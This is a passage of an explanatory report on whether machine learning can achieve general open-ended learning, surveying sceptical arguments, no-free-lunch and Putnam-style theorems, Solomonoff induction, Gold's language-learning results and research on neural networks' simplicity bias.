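# Can machine learning achieve general open-ended learning? Arguments that it never will and arguments that it will take time

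## What the claim says, and what "cannot" can mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data. Older programs followed rules that a person had written. Nearly all the well-known AI systems of the 2020s use machine learning, including the large language models (LLMs) behind chatbots. These systems learn an enormous amount before their release, whereas people keep learning new skills for decades, mostly without anyone telling them which ones to learn. Well-informed researchers disagree about whether a machine learning system could ever do the same. Some say that none ever will, some say only that the current kind never will, and others expect it within a few years.

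Grouping the first two answers together as scepticism is misleading, because evidence that refutes one sceptical claim may not count against another.

### How a machine learning system learns

Most of the argument concerns neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which hold whatever the network has learned. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in Transformer, compares the weights to knobs that set how strongly the network's units connect. A large language model has hundreds of billions of weights.

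Training adjusts the model's weights. The program takes an example from the training data, produces an output and compares it with the right answer. The size of the mistake is called the loss. The standard procedure, gradient descent, calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, then moves it a little that way. The program repeats this with more examples for a very long time. For a language model, each example is a stretch of text, and the right answer is whatever came next. Developers add later stages in which people or other models rate the answers, or in which the model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. They then usually freeze the weights and release the model.

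Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, give the usual formula for what training drives down:

$$R_{\text{train}}(f) = \frac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \dots + \ell_n}{n}$$

Here $f$ is the network and $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and so on are its losses on the first example, the second and the rest, so the whole expression is just the average mistake over $n$ training examples. What a developer actually cares about is the average mistake over everything the world might send:

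$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

The term in brackets is the loss when the network outputs $f(x)$ for an input $x$ whose right answer is $y$. The symbol $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution, meaning the range of cases and how often each occurs. A network generalises when a low value of the first quantity leads to a low value of the second, on cases it has never seen. Statistical theory guarantees this only if the training examples and the later cases come from the same $\mathcal{D}$. When they don't, which is called a distribution shift, the network may still do well, but the guarantee no longer applies. Quite a lot of the debate depends on the difference between "no guarantee of success" and "guaranteed failure".

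A model with frozen weights can still improve while in use through in-context learning, where it does better by using information in its context, such as something it has read or notes it has written. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes an example. ARC Prize, which runs tests of machine intelligence, gave OpenAI's model a set of unfamiliar games with no instructions. The model invented a compact shorthand for each game and carried its notes forward from turn to turn. One note was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract another to 2, then shorten the first to 1. The weights did not change, so the model would lose what it had learned if the notes were removed.

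A weight update, by contrast, changes the model itself. Continual learning means making a series of such changes after initial training without losing what the model had already learned. Some critics count only this as real learning. Others don't much care where a new skill is stored, as long as it lasts.

### "General" and "open-ended" are different properties

In this report, general open-ended learning means the ability to keep acquiring new skills and knowledge, with no fixed list of tasks and no point at which learning stops. The terms "general" and "open-ended" come from separate lines of research.

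On generality, ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The definition goes back to a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, who defined intelligence as how efficiently a learner acquires skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it got. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* explains that skill by itself is a poor measure, because a developer with unlimited training data can train a system to whatever level of skill is needed. For example, the Transformer article says its author had to log 50 supervised hours of driving before getting a licence in Florida, while the model behind Waymo's self-driving cars has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Both can drive, but the person has far better sample efficiency, meaning that she needed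 much less experience to learn.

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that human intelligence only looks general. The Decoder reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called him "just plain incorrect". ARC Prize's wording mostly avoids this dispute because it sets the target as whatever range of skills people have, whether or not that range is general.

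Open-endedness has a more mathematical definition. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine a system that turns out a sequence of artifacts (designs, strategies, proofs) in front of an observer who tries to predict them. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact number $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold. The first is novelty:

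$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and however far ahead you look, something still harder to predict lies further on. The other condition is learnability:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the history predicts any given artifact better. A television showing static fails on novelty because the viewer soon learns that it is random noise and then has nothing more to discover. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary, unrelated channels, each switch is a surprise, but learnability fails because having seen the earlier channels doesn't help the viewer predict the next one.

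A system can meet one of these definitions and not the other. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as open-ended because over its training it kept producing strategies that surprised professionals, and people who studied those strategies got better at beating it. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so it falls far short of ARC Prize's standard. Conversely, ARC Prize does not treat success at its own games as proof of AGI, partly because the games have closed-ended rules and goals.

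They also differ about who has to learn. ARC Prize measures how fast the system learns. In the formulas above, only the observer learns, and the result depends heavily on who the observer is. Hughes and colleagues imagine a machine that designs aircraft. A mouse can't make sense of the designs, an engineering student learns from them, and a far cleverer alien finds nothing new in them.

General open-ended learning is broad, as in ARC Prize's definition, and has no end, as in the other definition. It does not have to be as efficient as human learning, although a learner that needs a million times more experience than a person may never get to use its ability.

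Read literally, "without a point at which learning stops" would disqualify every human being. Hughes and colleagues distinguish systems that stay open-ended forever from systems that do so only up to some horizon. Their example of the limited kind is AdA, an agent that trains on a pool of 25 billion possible tasks in a simulated 3D world and starts to produce fewer new surprises after about a month. They also describe a person reading ever harder Wikipedia articles, who learns steadily until their memory fills up and they start to forget the earlier ones. A fair test is therefore whether a machine can keep learning for about as long as people do.

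### Four claims that sound alike

The in-principle claim says that no machine learning system could ever achieve general open-ended learning, whatever the time and resources. Landgrebe and Smith make this claim about AGI and call their thesis "modal and universal". They argue that living things and their surroundings keep departing from the patterns in past data, so nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of them, and a computer can only run models. A single success would refute the claim. Failures of present systems can't establish it, because it also covers systems that nobody has invented yet. Landgrebe and Smith concede this when they say that flawed benchmarks do not vindicate their thesis. They also accept that the brain is physical, and they don't dispute that a machine could compute its behaviour given the equations and the starting state. They deny that anyone could ever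 obtain those, so even the strongest "never" in this literature rests on a premise about what people can find out.

The infeasibility claim is that general open-ended machine learning is logically possible but would need more computation or data than anyone could ever have. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) defend it most clearly, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that some program with human-like behaviour exists, but they call the task of producing one "possible in principle but provably infeasible". They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to find such a program with flawless data on what people do in every sort of situation and free use of any learning method, present or future. She only has to beat chance by a small margin. They argue, using what they call the Ingenia Theorem,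 that her task is still intractable, meaning that the computing time grows too fast with the size of the problem to be practical.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim neither that human-level AI is impossible nor that it will come with time, so sorting arguments into "impossible" and "merely far off" would misclassify theirs. It would also hide that their claim depends on how fast the difficulty grows. An objection to Landgrebe and Smith's idea that mathematics cannot model living systems does not affect van Rooij and colleagues' argument, because they believe mathematics can model such systems.

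A method claim is the narrower claim that one kind of system cannot achieve general open-ended learning, though another might. LeCun makes the best-known claim of this kind. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported his view that LLMs will never reach humanlike intelligence because they lack a "world model" that predicts the consequences of actions. But LeCun has founded a company to build world models, largely from video, and expects them to be the next revolution in AI.

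Anyone making a method claim must say precisely which method they mean, and it is easy to blur what the claim covers. *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, sets out the arithmetic LeCun was still using in November 2026 to argue that training on text alone will never produce human-level intelligence. A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens (roughly, words) at about three bytes each, or roughly 100 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerve delivers about two megabytes a second, which comes to about the same total. Raw bytes are a doubtful measure of experience, since most of what the eye takes in repeats what it took in a moment earlier. Even if the comparison is fair, it counts only against training on text alone, not against a language model that also trains on video.

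Hughes and colleagues also make a method claim, and they are openly hopeful about open-ended AI. They argue that a model trained on a fixed dataset cannot stay novel forever to an observer who can also learn that dataset. They name two ways around this limit. Developers keep retraining models on new data, and a model can in principle combine old ideas into new ones in its context, if something outside the model checks the results.

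The remaining claim, the only-in-time claim, is that machine learning can achieve general open-ended learning but still has far to go. In January 2026, according to Kahn, Hassabis said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, that one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary, and that it would take five to ten years. He listed continuous learning and learning from just a few examples among the missing abilities. By October, The Free Press Journal reported, he expected AGI within two to three years. A claim of this kind needs a date, or at least a rate of progress, to be testable, because no one can disprove that something will happen eventually.

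People can hold more than one of these claims at once. Hassabis's January remarks combined an only-in-time claim about machine learning with a mild method claim, since he didn't expect models built exactly like today's to be enough. The claims also have a logical order, which affects how evidence bears on them. If a language model with frozen weights achieved general open-ended learning tomorrow, all four claims would be false. If every such model failed for the next ten years, that would considerably strengthen the method claim but barely strengthen the in-principle claim.

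### Five kinds of obstacle

Sorting claims by strength says nothing about why the thing is supposed to be out of reach. For that there is a taxonomy by the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, translates well-known arguments against language models into the vocabulary of the theory of computation. His yardstick is human-level language generation, which is not the same thing as open-ended learning, but the categories carry over:

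1. The task is uncomputable, so no computer of any kind could do it. Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems goes here.
2. The task is computable but intractable. Jerry Fodor argued that human-level thinking has to solve the "frame problem", roughly that of working out which of one's beliefs a new fact bears on, and the general form of that problem is intractable.
3. A program for the task exists and would run fast enough, but a language model cannot learn it from any feasible amount of data. Guerzhoy puts van Rooij and colleagues here.
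4. The model cannot represent the solution at all, however long it trains. He reads the "stochastic parrots" criticism this way, because it likens language models to n-gram models, which look only at the last few words and cannot add two arbitrary numbers.
5. The task is not a computation in the first place, so talk of computing it is a category error. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that text by itself cannot in principle teach meaning.

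Guerzhoy further divides the first two kinds by whether the critic says "is" or "may be". A claim that something is uncomputable needs a proof, but a claim that it may be uncomputable is a conjecture, and it's reasonable to hold it to a lower standard.

Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many of the arguments are about learnability, the third kind, even when they seem to claim more. LeCun's complaint about world models is one example. Universal approximation theorems show that a big enough network can represent an extremely wide range of functions, so a world model could presumably exist inside one, but it is uncertain whether training on text would ever produce it. In 2020 Bender and Koller tried OpenAI's GPT-2 on the prompt "Three plus five equals", and suggested that completing it correctly was beyond any pure language model. Within months, GPT-3 could do such sums. Guerzhoy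 reads their suggestion as a claim about how much a model can learn from text, presented as a claim about what no model could ever learn from it.

The finding should carry slightly less weight because it follows partly from the sorting rule. When a critic says that a model lacks some mechanism, Guerzhoy classifies the objection as one about learnability by default, because of those approximation theorems. Landgrebe and Smith object that the theorems cover only fixed functions over a bounded range of inputs, and that real environments have neither. But their own central argument, that nobody can adequately sample what human intelligence does, is also a claim about learning from data.

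Guerzhoy also finds arguments that sound contingent but would, if correct, establish a fundamental limit that nobody has yet shown to exist. The psychologist Gary Marcus's criticism seems to be one. He holds that human-level language needs symbolic reasoning, which language models cannot do. He might mean only that current designs cannot do it, and a later design might. Guerzhoy notes that the criticism can also mean that symbolic reasoning is intractable for any neural network of any size. That claim is still unproven, and a critic who moves to it from the narrower one needs a much stronger argument.

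"Cannot" can also mean that success can't be guaranteed. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) groups dozens of impossibility theorems by the mechanism behind them, such as the limits of deduction or of inferring rules from finite experience. It concludes that the deductive theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security. Many "cannot" results have that form. They show that no method succeeds in every case, or that nobody can prove in advance that it will, but people also learn without such guarantees.

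### Which systems, and would it rule out people?

An argument that machines cannot learn this way may cover only some systems and some kinds of data. An argument about training on text does not cover robots, and one about frozen weights does not cover models that keep updating. Arguments that claim to cover everything are harder to assess. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) replies to van Rooij and colleagues that their proof concerns learners facing arbitrary data, while human behaviour is highly structured. It adds that the same reasoning would make it intractable to learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks did in 2012. The networks succeeded because their design gave them an inductive bias suited to natural images, meaning a built-in preference for some explanations over others that fit the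 data equally well. An argument that ignores inductive bias may not apply to the learners people would actually build.

The other question is whether the argument would also rule out human learning. ARC Prize calls the human mind the only existence proof of general intelligence, so an argument that rules it out must contain a mistake. Van Rooij and colleagues can answer that their result concerns the search for a mind, and would hold even if running one were easy. But human minds still had to arise somehow. Guerzhoy argues that if physical processes on Earth produced people, and producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP (every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists doubt) or something exponentially unlikely happened here. A defender could reply that evolution, unlike Dr. Ingenia, never had to match a target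 set in advance. But an engineer doesn't strictly have to match one either, if the aim is a machine that keeps learning rather than a copy of a person.

Landgrebe and Smith say that the brain responds adequately, without any preparation, to situations that no model could capture, and that this ability is what intelligence is. Since they also insist that the brain is purely material, they need to explain why one material system can do this and no machine that learns ever will.

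## Theorems on learners for every possible world

In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies expecting the future to resemble the past. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) presents his argument as a dilemma. Logic can't justify the expectation, since we can suppose without contradiction that the sun won't rise tomorrow. Experience can't justify it either, because "it has always worked before" is a reason only if the future resembles the past, which is what we were trying to justify.

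Several later theorems formalize the first half of this argument. They concern a learner that must be ready for any possible world, and some people cite them as proof that a general learning machine cannot exist.

### No free lunch

The best known of these theorems comes from David Wolpert, who published it in the 1990s. A very small case contains nearly everything in it. Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no for each of four inputs, A to D. Each input has two possible answers, so any of 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 functions could be the true one. The learner then sees the correct answers for A, B and C. Fourteen of the functions disagree with at least one of those answers, which leaves two:

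| Input | Correct answer | First remaining function | Second remaining function |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | no | no |
| C | yes | yes | yes |
| D | not yet seen | yes | no |

A learner that guesses "yes" for D is right if the first function is the true one and wrong if the second is. The reverse holds for a guess of "no", so either guess is right for one of the two functions, an average of one half. There are eight possible sets of answers for A, B and C, and each leaves two such functions. Every learner, whether a neural network, a coin flip or a rule that always predicts the opposite of the pattern, therefore averages exactly one half over all 16 functions.

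The same count works for any number of inputs and answers. With $n$ possible inputs, $k$ possible answers and $m$ inputs already seen, $k^{n-m}$ functions fit the data. At any unseen input, exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them give each possible answer, so the data alone favour none.

A learner that does better must therefore start with an inductive bias that favours some functions over others. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show how natural such a bias can feel. Their example is a function whose inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18. It returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. Most people would say it returns 0 for 0, but the formula $x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$, in arithmetic that wraps round at 19, fits the three observations just as well and returns 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit them, split equally among the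 19 possible answers for 0. The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar point earlier about patterns in general, and Brcic and Yampolskiy describe no free lunch as a formal version of his riddle.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a learner that starts with no bias can't work out the right one from the problems it has met before. If each past problem is treated as one observation and the next problem as the unseen input, the same counting argument applies. In their toy version of evolution, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed function and dies if it gives the wrong answer to the day's question. After three days, all the survivors have answered three questions correctly. But if the first generation contained every function equally often, the survivors do no better than chance on day four.

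Wolpert's theorem depends on counting all functions equally. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, Rao and colleagues objected early on that this amounts to assuming a completely random universe, where learning is impossible anyway. Wolpert wrote that he was not claiming that all algorithms do equally well in practice. Sterkenburg and Grünwald prefer a version that doesn't average over functions, in which every rule for turning data into conclusions does badly in some situation where another rule does well. This version is weaker but in one way more telling, because the learner fails at something another learner could have learned.

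### A sequence that defeats its predictor

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an argument of this second kind. His target was Rudolf Carnap's attempt to write down a formal method for learning from evidence. Putnam wanted such a method to detect every pattern that a computer could generate, and also to be something a computer could carry out. He proved that no method can do both. In a simplified form, the proof is a recipe:

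1. Take any program that reads a string of 0s and 1s and predicts the next digit.
2. Run it on the empty string and write down the opposite of its prediction. This is the first digit.
3. Run it on that digit and write down the opposite of its new prediction as the second digit.
4. Carry on in the same way forever.

The predictor gets every digit wrong. The sequence is still computable because the recipe is a program that runs the predictor and flips its output. If the predictor gives probabilities, the recipe picks a digit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 50%.

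The sequence that defeats a predictor can be simple. Take a predictor that expects whichever digit has been more common so far, and expects 0 in a tie. It starts by predicting 0, so the first digit is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second digit is 0. The digits are now tied, so it predicts 0 and the third digit is 1. This repeats forever, so the predictor gets every digit of 101010... wrong, even though the pattern is easy to see.

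Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) continue Putnam's programme in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*. They study methods that assign a probability to every hypothesis in a language rich enough for science, which has to include arithmetic. The standard framework gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. A formula of arithmetic that defined these probabilities would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula can do that. Mercier and colleagues find that the most natural weaker framework makes the probabilities definable but still not computable, so an ideal scientist of this sort can't be a computer program. But working scientists don't assign a probability to every sentence of arithmetic, so it's unclear that a machine would need to.

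### The universal predictor and the price of approaching it

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff showed what a predictor could do if it did not have to be computable. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes his predictor in detail. It averages the predictions of all programs, giving shorter programs larger starting weights. After every digit, it multiplies each program's weight by the probability that the program had given to that digit. Programs that predict well soon dominate the average.

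Write $\mu_i(x)$ for the probability that program $i$ gives to a whole sequence $x$, and $w_i$ for its starting weight. The mixture gives the sequence the probability

$$\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

No term in this sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu_i(x) + \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The left side is the mixture's total loss over the sequence, and the first term on the right is program $i$'s total loss, so the mixture's loss can exceed the program's by at most a fixed number. If a program 1,000 bits long has a starting weight of $2^{-1000}$, the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than that program in total, whether the sequence has a thousand digits or a trillion. A similar bound holds for sequences that involve chance. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* explains that the expected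 total of the squared differences between Solomonoff's probabilities and the true ones is at most about the length of the shortest program for the true ones, which is called their Kolmogorov complexity. Because this total is finite even over an endless sequence, the errors must shrink towards zero.

No computer can run this predictor. If one could, Putnam's recipe would produce a computable sequence that the predictor always got wrong, yet the bound guarantees that it learns every computable sequence. A program can approach Solomonoff's predictions by running more programs for longer. But it can't compute how close it is, partly because no general test can distinguish a slow program from one that will never produce more output. Stopping the approximation by any fixed rule gives an ordinary computable predictor, to which Putnam's recipe applies. Any predictor with Solomonoff's guarantee must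 be incomputable, a result that *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) credits to Solomonoff.

A more modest aim would be a short program that learns every sequence up to some level of complexity. Shane Legg, in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved in 2006 that this is impossible too. He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Let $K$ stand for Kolmogorov complexity, and suppose that a predictor $p$ can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. Then, for some constant $c$ that does not depend on $n$ or $p$,

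$$K(p) > n - c$$

The proof uses Putnam's recipe again. Applied to $p$, the recipe produces a sequence that $p$ cannot learn, so that sequence must have complexity greater than $n$. But the sequence comes from $p$ plus a short flipping instruction, so it is at most slightly more complex than $p$. Therefore $p$'s complexity is roughly $n$ or more.

Legg also shows that this bound is almost exact. A predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits can run all the programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and copy one whose output matches the sequence so far. It has to store how many of those programs run forever, and that number takes up most of its length. So powerful predictors exist, but they can't be simple. Legg adds that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some predictors above a moderate complexity are powerful but can't be proved to be.

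Legg's theorem limits only which sets of sequences a fixed program can learn without exception. A short program that detects repetition can still learn any repeating sequence, even if the repeated block is a million random digits. The theorem allows a very high $n$ for a large language model because the model has so many weights, but it does not guarantee that training will reach that $n$.

### Naming a language and speaking it

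Mark Gold's 1967 theorem is about learning a language from examples alone. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe the problem as a game. A language is a set of strings, such as all the grammatical sentences of English, and the learner knows a list of candidate languages that includes the true one. An adversary picks the true language from the list and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. The adversary never says which strings are *not* in the language. After each string the learner names a candidate, and it wins if from some point on it always names the right one.

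Gold's counterexample is the collection of all finite languages plus one infinite language that contains every string. The adversary repeats one string until the learner guesses the language that contains only that string. The learner has to guess it eventually, since it might be the true one. The adversary then adds a second string and waits for the learner to guess the two-string language, then adds a third, and so on. If the learner fails to make one of these guesses, it has failed on a finite language. Otherwise, the adversary ends up listing every string in the infinite language, and the learner never settles on a guess.

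Linguists have often used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with strong expectations about grammar. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) notes that the theorem's impossibility result holds even for the languages that finite automata produce, which are far simpler than English.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the task and got the opposite answer. Their learner only has to produce new strings that belong to the language, rather than identify the language. They proved that one algorithm can eventually do this without error for every countable collection of infinite languages (one that can be arranged in a numbered list). One of their examples shows why this is easier. Suppose the candidates are "all strings" and "all strings of even length", and the learner has seen a thousand strings of even length. It can't tell which language is the true one, but any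 new string of even length belongs to both.

With longer lists the obvious strategy is to pick the first candidate that contains everything seen so far, and generate from that. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) explains how this can get stuck: if a language that is too large comes before the true one, no example will ever rule it out. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm avoids the trap by narrowing down. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) describes the steps:

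1. Go through the list and keep the candidates that contain all the examples so far and lie inside every candidate already kept.
2. Look only as far down the list as the number of examples seen.
3. Generate a new string from the last candidate kept, which is also the smallest.

After enough examples, the candidates the algorithm keeps include the true language, and every later candidate is contained in it, so everything the algorithm produces from then on is valid.

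The algorithm may sacrifice breadth by generating strings from an ever narrower part of the true language. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) records that Kleinberg and Mullainathan left open whether this sacrifice is necessary, and *On the Limits of Language Generation* showed that for a large family of language models it usually is. In the even-length example, a generator could produce "aa", "aaaa", "aaaaaa" and so on forever. Every string would be new and correct, but an observer would soon be able to predict them all, so the generator would fail the novelty condition that Hughes and colleagues set for open-endedness.

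So a machine that has only seen examples can produce valid new sentences without identifying the grammar. The theorem doesn't extend to finding out how the world works, which is more like Gold's task. Even there, Gold's learner fails only when it must allow for a very wide range of candidate languages.

### What the theorems rule out

These results show that no learner succeeds on every function, every computable sequence or every language in a broad collection. General open-ended learning requires much less, because the machine only has to cope with this world, for about as long as people do.

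*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), co-authored by LeCun, argues that no free lunch undermines definitions of AGI that claim true generality. This is correct as an argument about definitions, but it counts equally against human generality, as the paper accepts. Hassabis replied to an earlier version of LeCun's view that he was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, Hassabis also accepted that no free lunch constrains any practical, finite system. They seem to agree about the mathematics but not about what "general" means.

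The theorems apply to people too. The count in the four-input example doesn't depend on how the learner arrives at its guess, so a human brain also averages one half on input D. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the no-free-lunch theorems cover formal rules, and may not cover everyday reasoning if some of it is irreducibly informal. But informal reasoning doesn't help with input D, because both remaining functions fit everything that anyone has seen. Putnam's recipe, by contrast, requires a predictor that a computer can run, so someone who believes that the brain does something no computer could do may exempt people from it. Putnam's theorem doesn't support that belief, which needs a separate argument.

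To derive the in-principle claim from these theorems, a sceptic must add the premise that the tasks of the actual world suit the human inductive bias but not any bias a machine could have. The theorems treat all possible worlds alike, so they can't support a premise about the actual one.

### Real data and the preference for simple functions

The usual explanation of why machine learning works is that our world has a lot of structure and neural networks happen to favour it. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) make the most detailed case for this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. They start from the fact that random data don't compress. At most about one string in a million has a description 21 bits shorter than itself. If all datasets were equally likely, almost every one would be noise, with nothing to learn. By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks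 to compress the labels in several image and table datasets, most of the label sets shrank to well below the size that random labels would need.

They then tested the networks for a bias towards simplicity. One test used networks designed for photographs, which are built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related. The team turned tables about airline delays and advertising clicks into images by making each column a pixel, so which pixels were neighbours was arbitrary. The networks still learned to predict well. In another test, the team measured the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to number sequences such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from the formula $(2+i) \times i$. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer.

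GPT-3 might have learned this tendency from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2, whose weights were random. These produced simple repeating sequences far more often than chance would, and trained copies did so even more often.

Mingard and colleagues reached a similar result in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). They gave networks random weights and recorded which yes-or-no function each one computed. Sterkenburg reports that a function's probability fell roughly as $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity based on a standard compression algorithm. The paper also discusses settings in which this preference for simple functions disappears. Some types of network enter a "chaotic regime" if their starting weights vary widely enough, and in the extreme case every function becomes equally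 likely. Such a network is like the learner in the four-input example. Developers don't typically use those settings.

People also cite no free lunch to argue that a human expert must choose the right learner for each problem. Goldblum and colleagues answer with a calculation. Suppose a program tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-out examples and keeps the best one. With more than 99% probability, that model's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. So a machine can do much of the choosing, as long as one of the models suits the problem and the new cases resemble the old ones.

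Critics of this explanation mostly accept the experiments but question what "simple" means. Sterkenburg points out that every predictor, even one that seems absurd, favours sequences that are short in *some* code. The claim that networks prefer simplicity therefore has content only once someone specifies the code, and it then describes one particular bias that suits some data and not others. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, add that classical theory proves a link between good generalisation and a small *class* of models. The classes available to modern networks are too large for those theorems to be useful. The newer explanations refer instead to the simplicity of the single function a network learns, and Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that no theorem connects that to generalisation.

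Goldblum and colleagues do use a theorem that seems to make the connection. Suppose that before seeing the data someone gives each function $f$ a probability $P(f)$. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the error on new cases satisfies

$$R(f) \le R_{\text{train}}(f) + \sqrt{\frac{\log\frac{1}{P(f)} + \log\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples. A function that fits the data well and had a high $P(f)$ will also do well on new data from the same source. If $P$ favours short programs, the theorem rewards simplicity. But it holds for any $P$ chosen in advance, including one that favours formulas like the odd one above. It can't explain why functions with a high $P(f)$ under the first choice so often fit real data. The experiments show that they do, which is good evidence about the world but not a mathematical guarantee.

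Other experiments have found tasks where the preference for simplicity hurts performance. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to redesign the activation function, the calculation that each unit of a network performs on its input. For images, the algorithm produced almost exactly the standard design. For tables, some numerical predictions and certain algorithmic puzzles, it found designs that favour more complex functions and work better. This doesn't really contradict Goldblum and colleagues' result on tables, since a bias can be good enough for a task without being the best one available.

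*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on data in which several features each predicted the answer perfectly. The networks used only the simplest feature. Scrambling that feature reduced performance to about chance, and scrambling all the others made no difference. Such a network would perform poorly if the simple feature stopped being reliable, as can happen under distribution shift.

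Some limits are specific to the transformer, the design behind most language models. Goldblum and colleagues say it spends a bounded amount of computation on each input, which keeps it from carrying out many simple procedures that would generalise well. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) uses no free lunch to defend specialised models on similar grounds. A specialised model is built to match one kind of structure, while someone has to check whether a language model matches it. The paper describes this as a weaker claim than saying that language models cannot solve such tasks in principle. Both arguments support at most a method claim.

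### Where a bias can come from

Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think machine learning needs a general assumption that the world is easy to learn. In their view, a standard learning algorithm takes as input both the data and a model containing the assumptions for the particular problem. Theory can then show that the algorithm does about as well as that model allows. This works for an engineer who has one problem and some knowledge of it. It is harder to apply to a machine meant to keep learning new kinds of things, because the machine would have to find its own models. The bias it uses to find them would also need a source.

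Ebtekar and colleagues address this more directly. They prefer predictors that are *accessible*, meaning easy to specify given the information a learner already has. A learner with an internet connection can specify the text of *Hamlet* in a short command, while one without it might have to spell out the whole play. They redefine Solomonoff's predictor relative to the information the learner already has, and prove that another predictor can beat it only to the extent that the other predictor's code already contains information about the data. They suggest that evolution got its first bias in a similar way, because molecules form simple computing devices more easily than complicated ones. The first creatures would therefore not have been a fair sample of all possible functions.

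This deals with part of an objection that Sterkenburg had raised a few months earlier. There are infinitely many versions of Solomonoff's predictor, one for each choice of programming language, and the original theory doesn't specify which to use. Ebtekar and colleagues choose the language based on the learner's situation. They also cite early evidence that the leading AI systems roughly approximate their ideal. Sterkenburg's other criticism still seems right here. With a suitable choice of language, *any* computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor, but no computable method has that predictor's guarantee, so knowing that a system is an approximation is of little help to an engineer in predicting where it will fail.

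Language offers a more concrete test, because Gold's theorem implies that a learner without corrections needs a bias. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment with "impossible" languages, versions of English altered to break rules that human languages seem to obey. Language models learned every altered version less easily than ordinary English. The paper concludes that these networks have soft preferences that partly match the structure of human language. Engineers did not have to write a grammar into the networks, but they did have to find a design that had such preferences. Van Rooij and colleagues' Ingenia Theorem concerns how hard that general kind of search must be.

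## Proofs from the limits of computation

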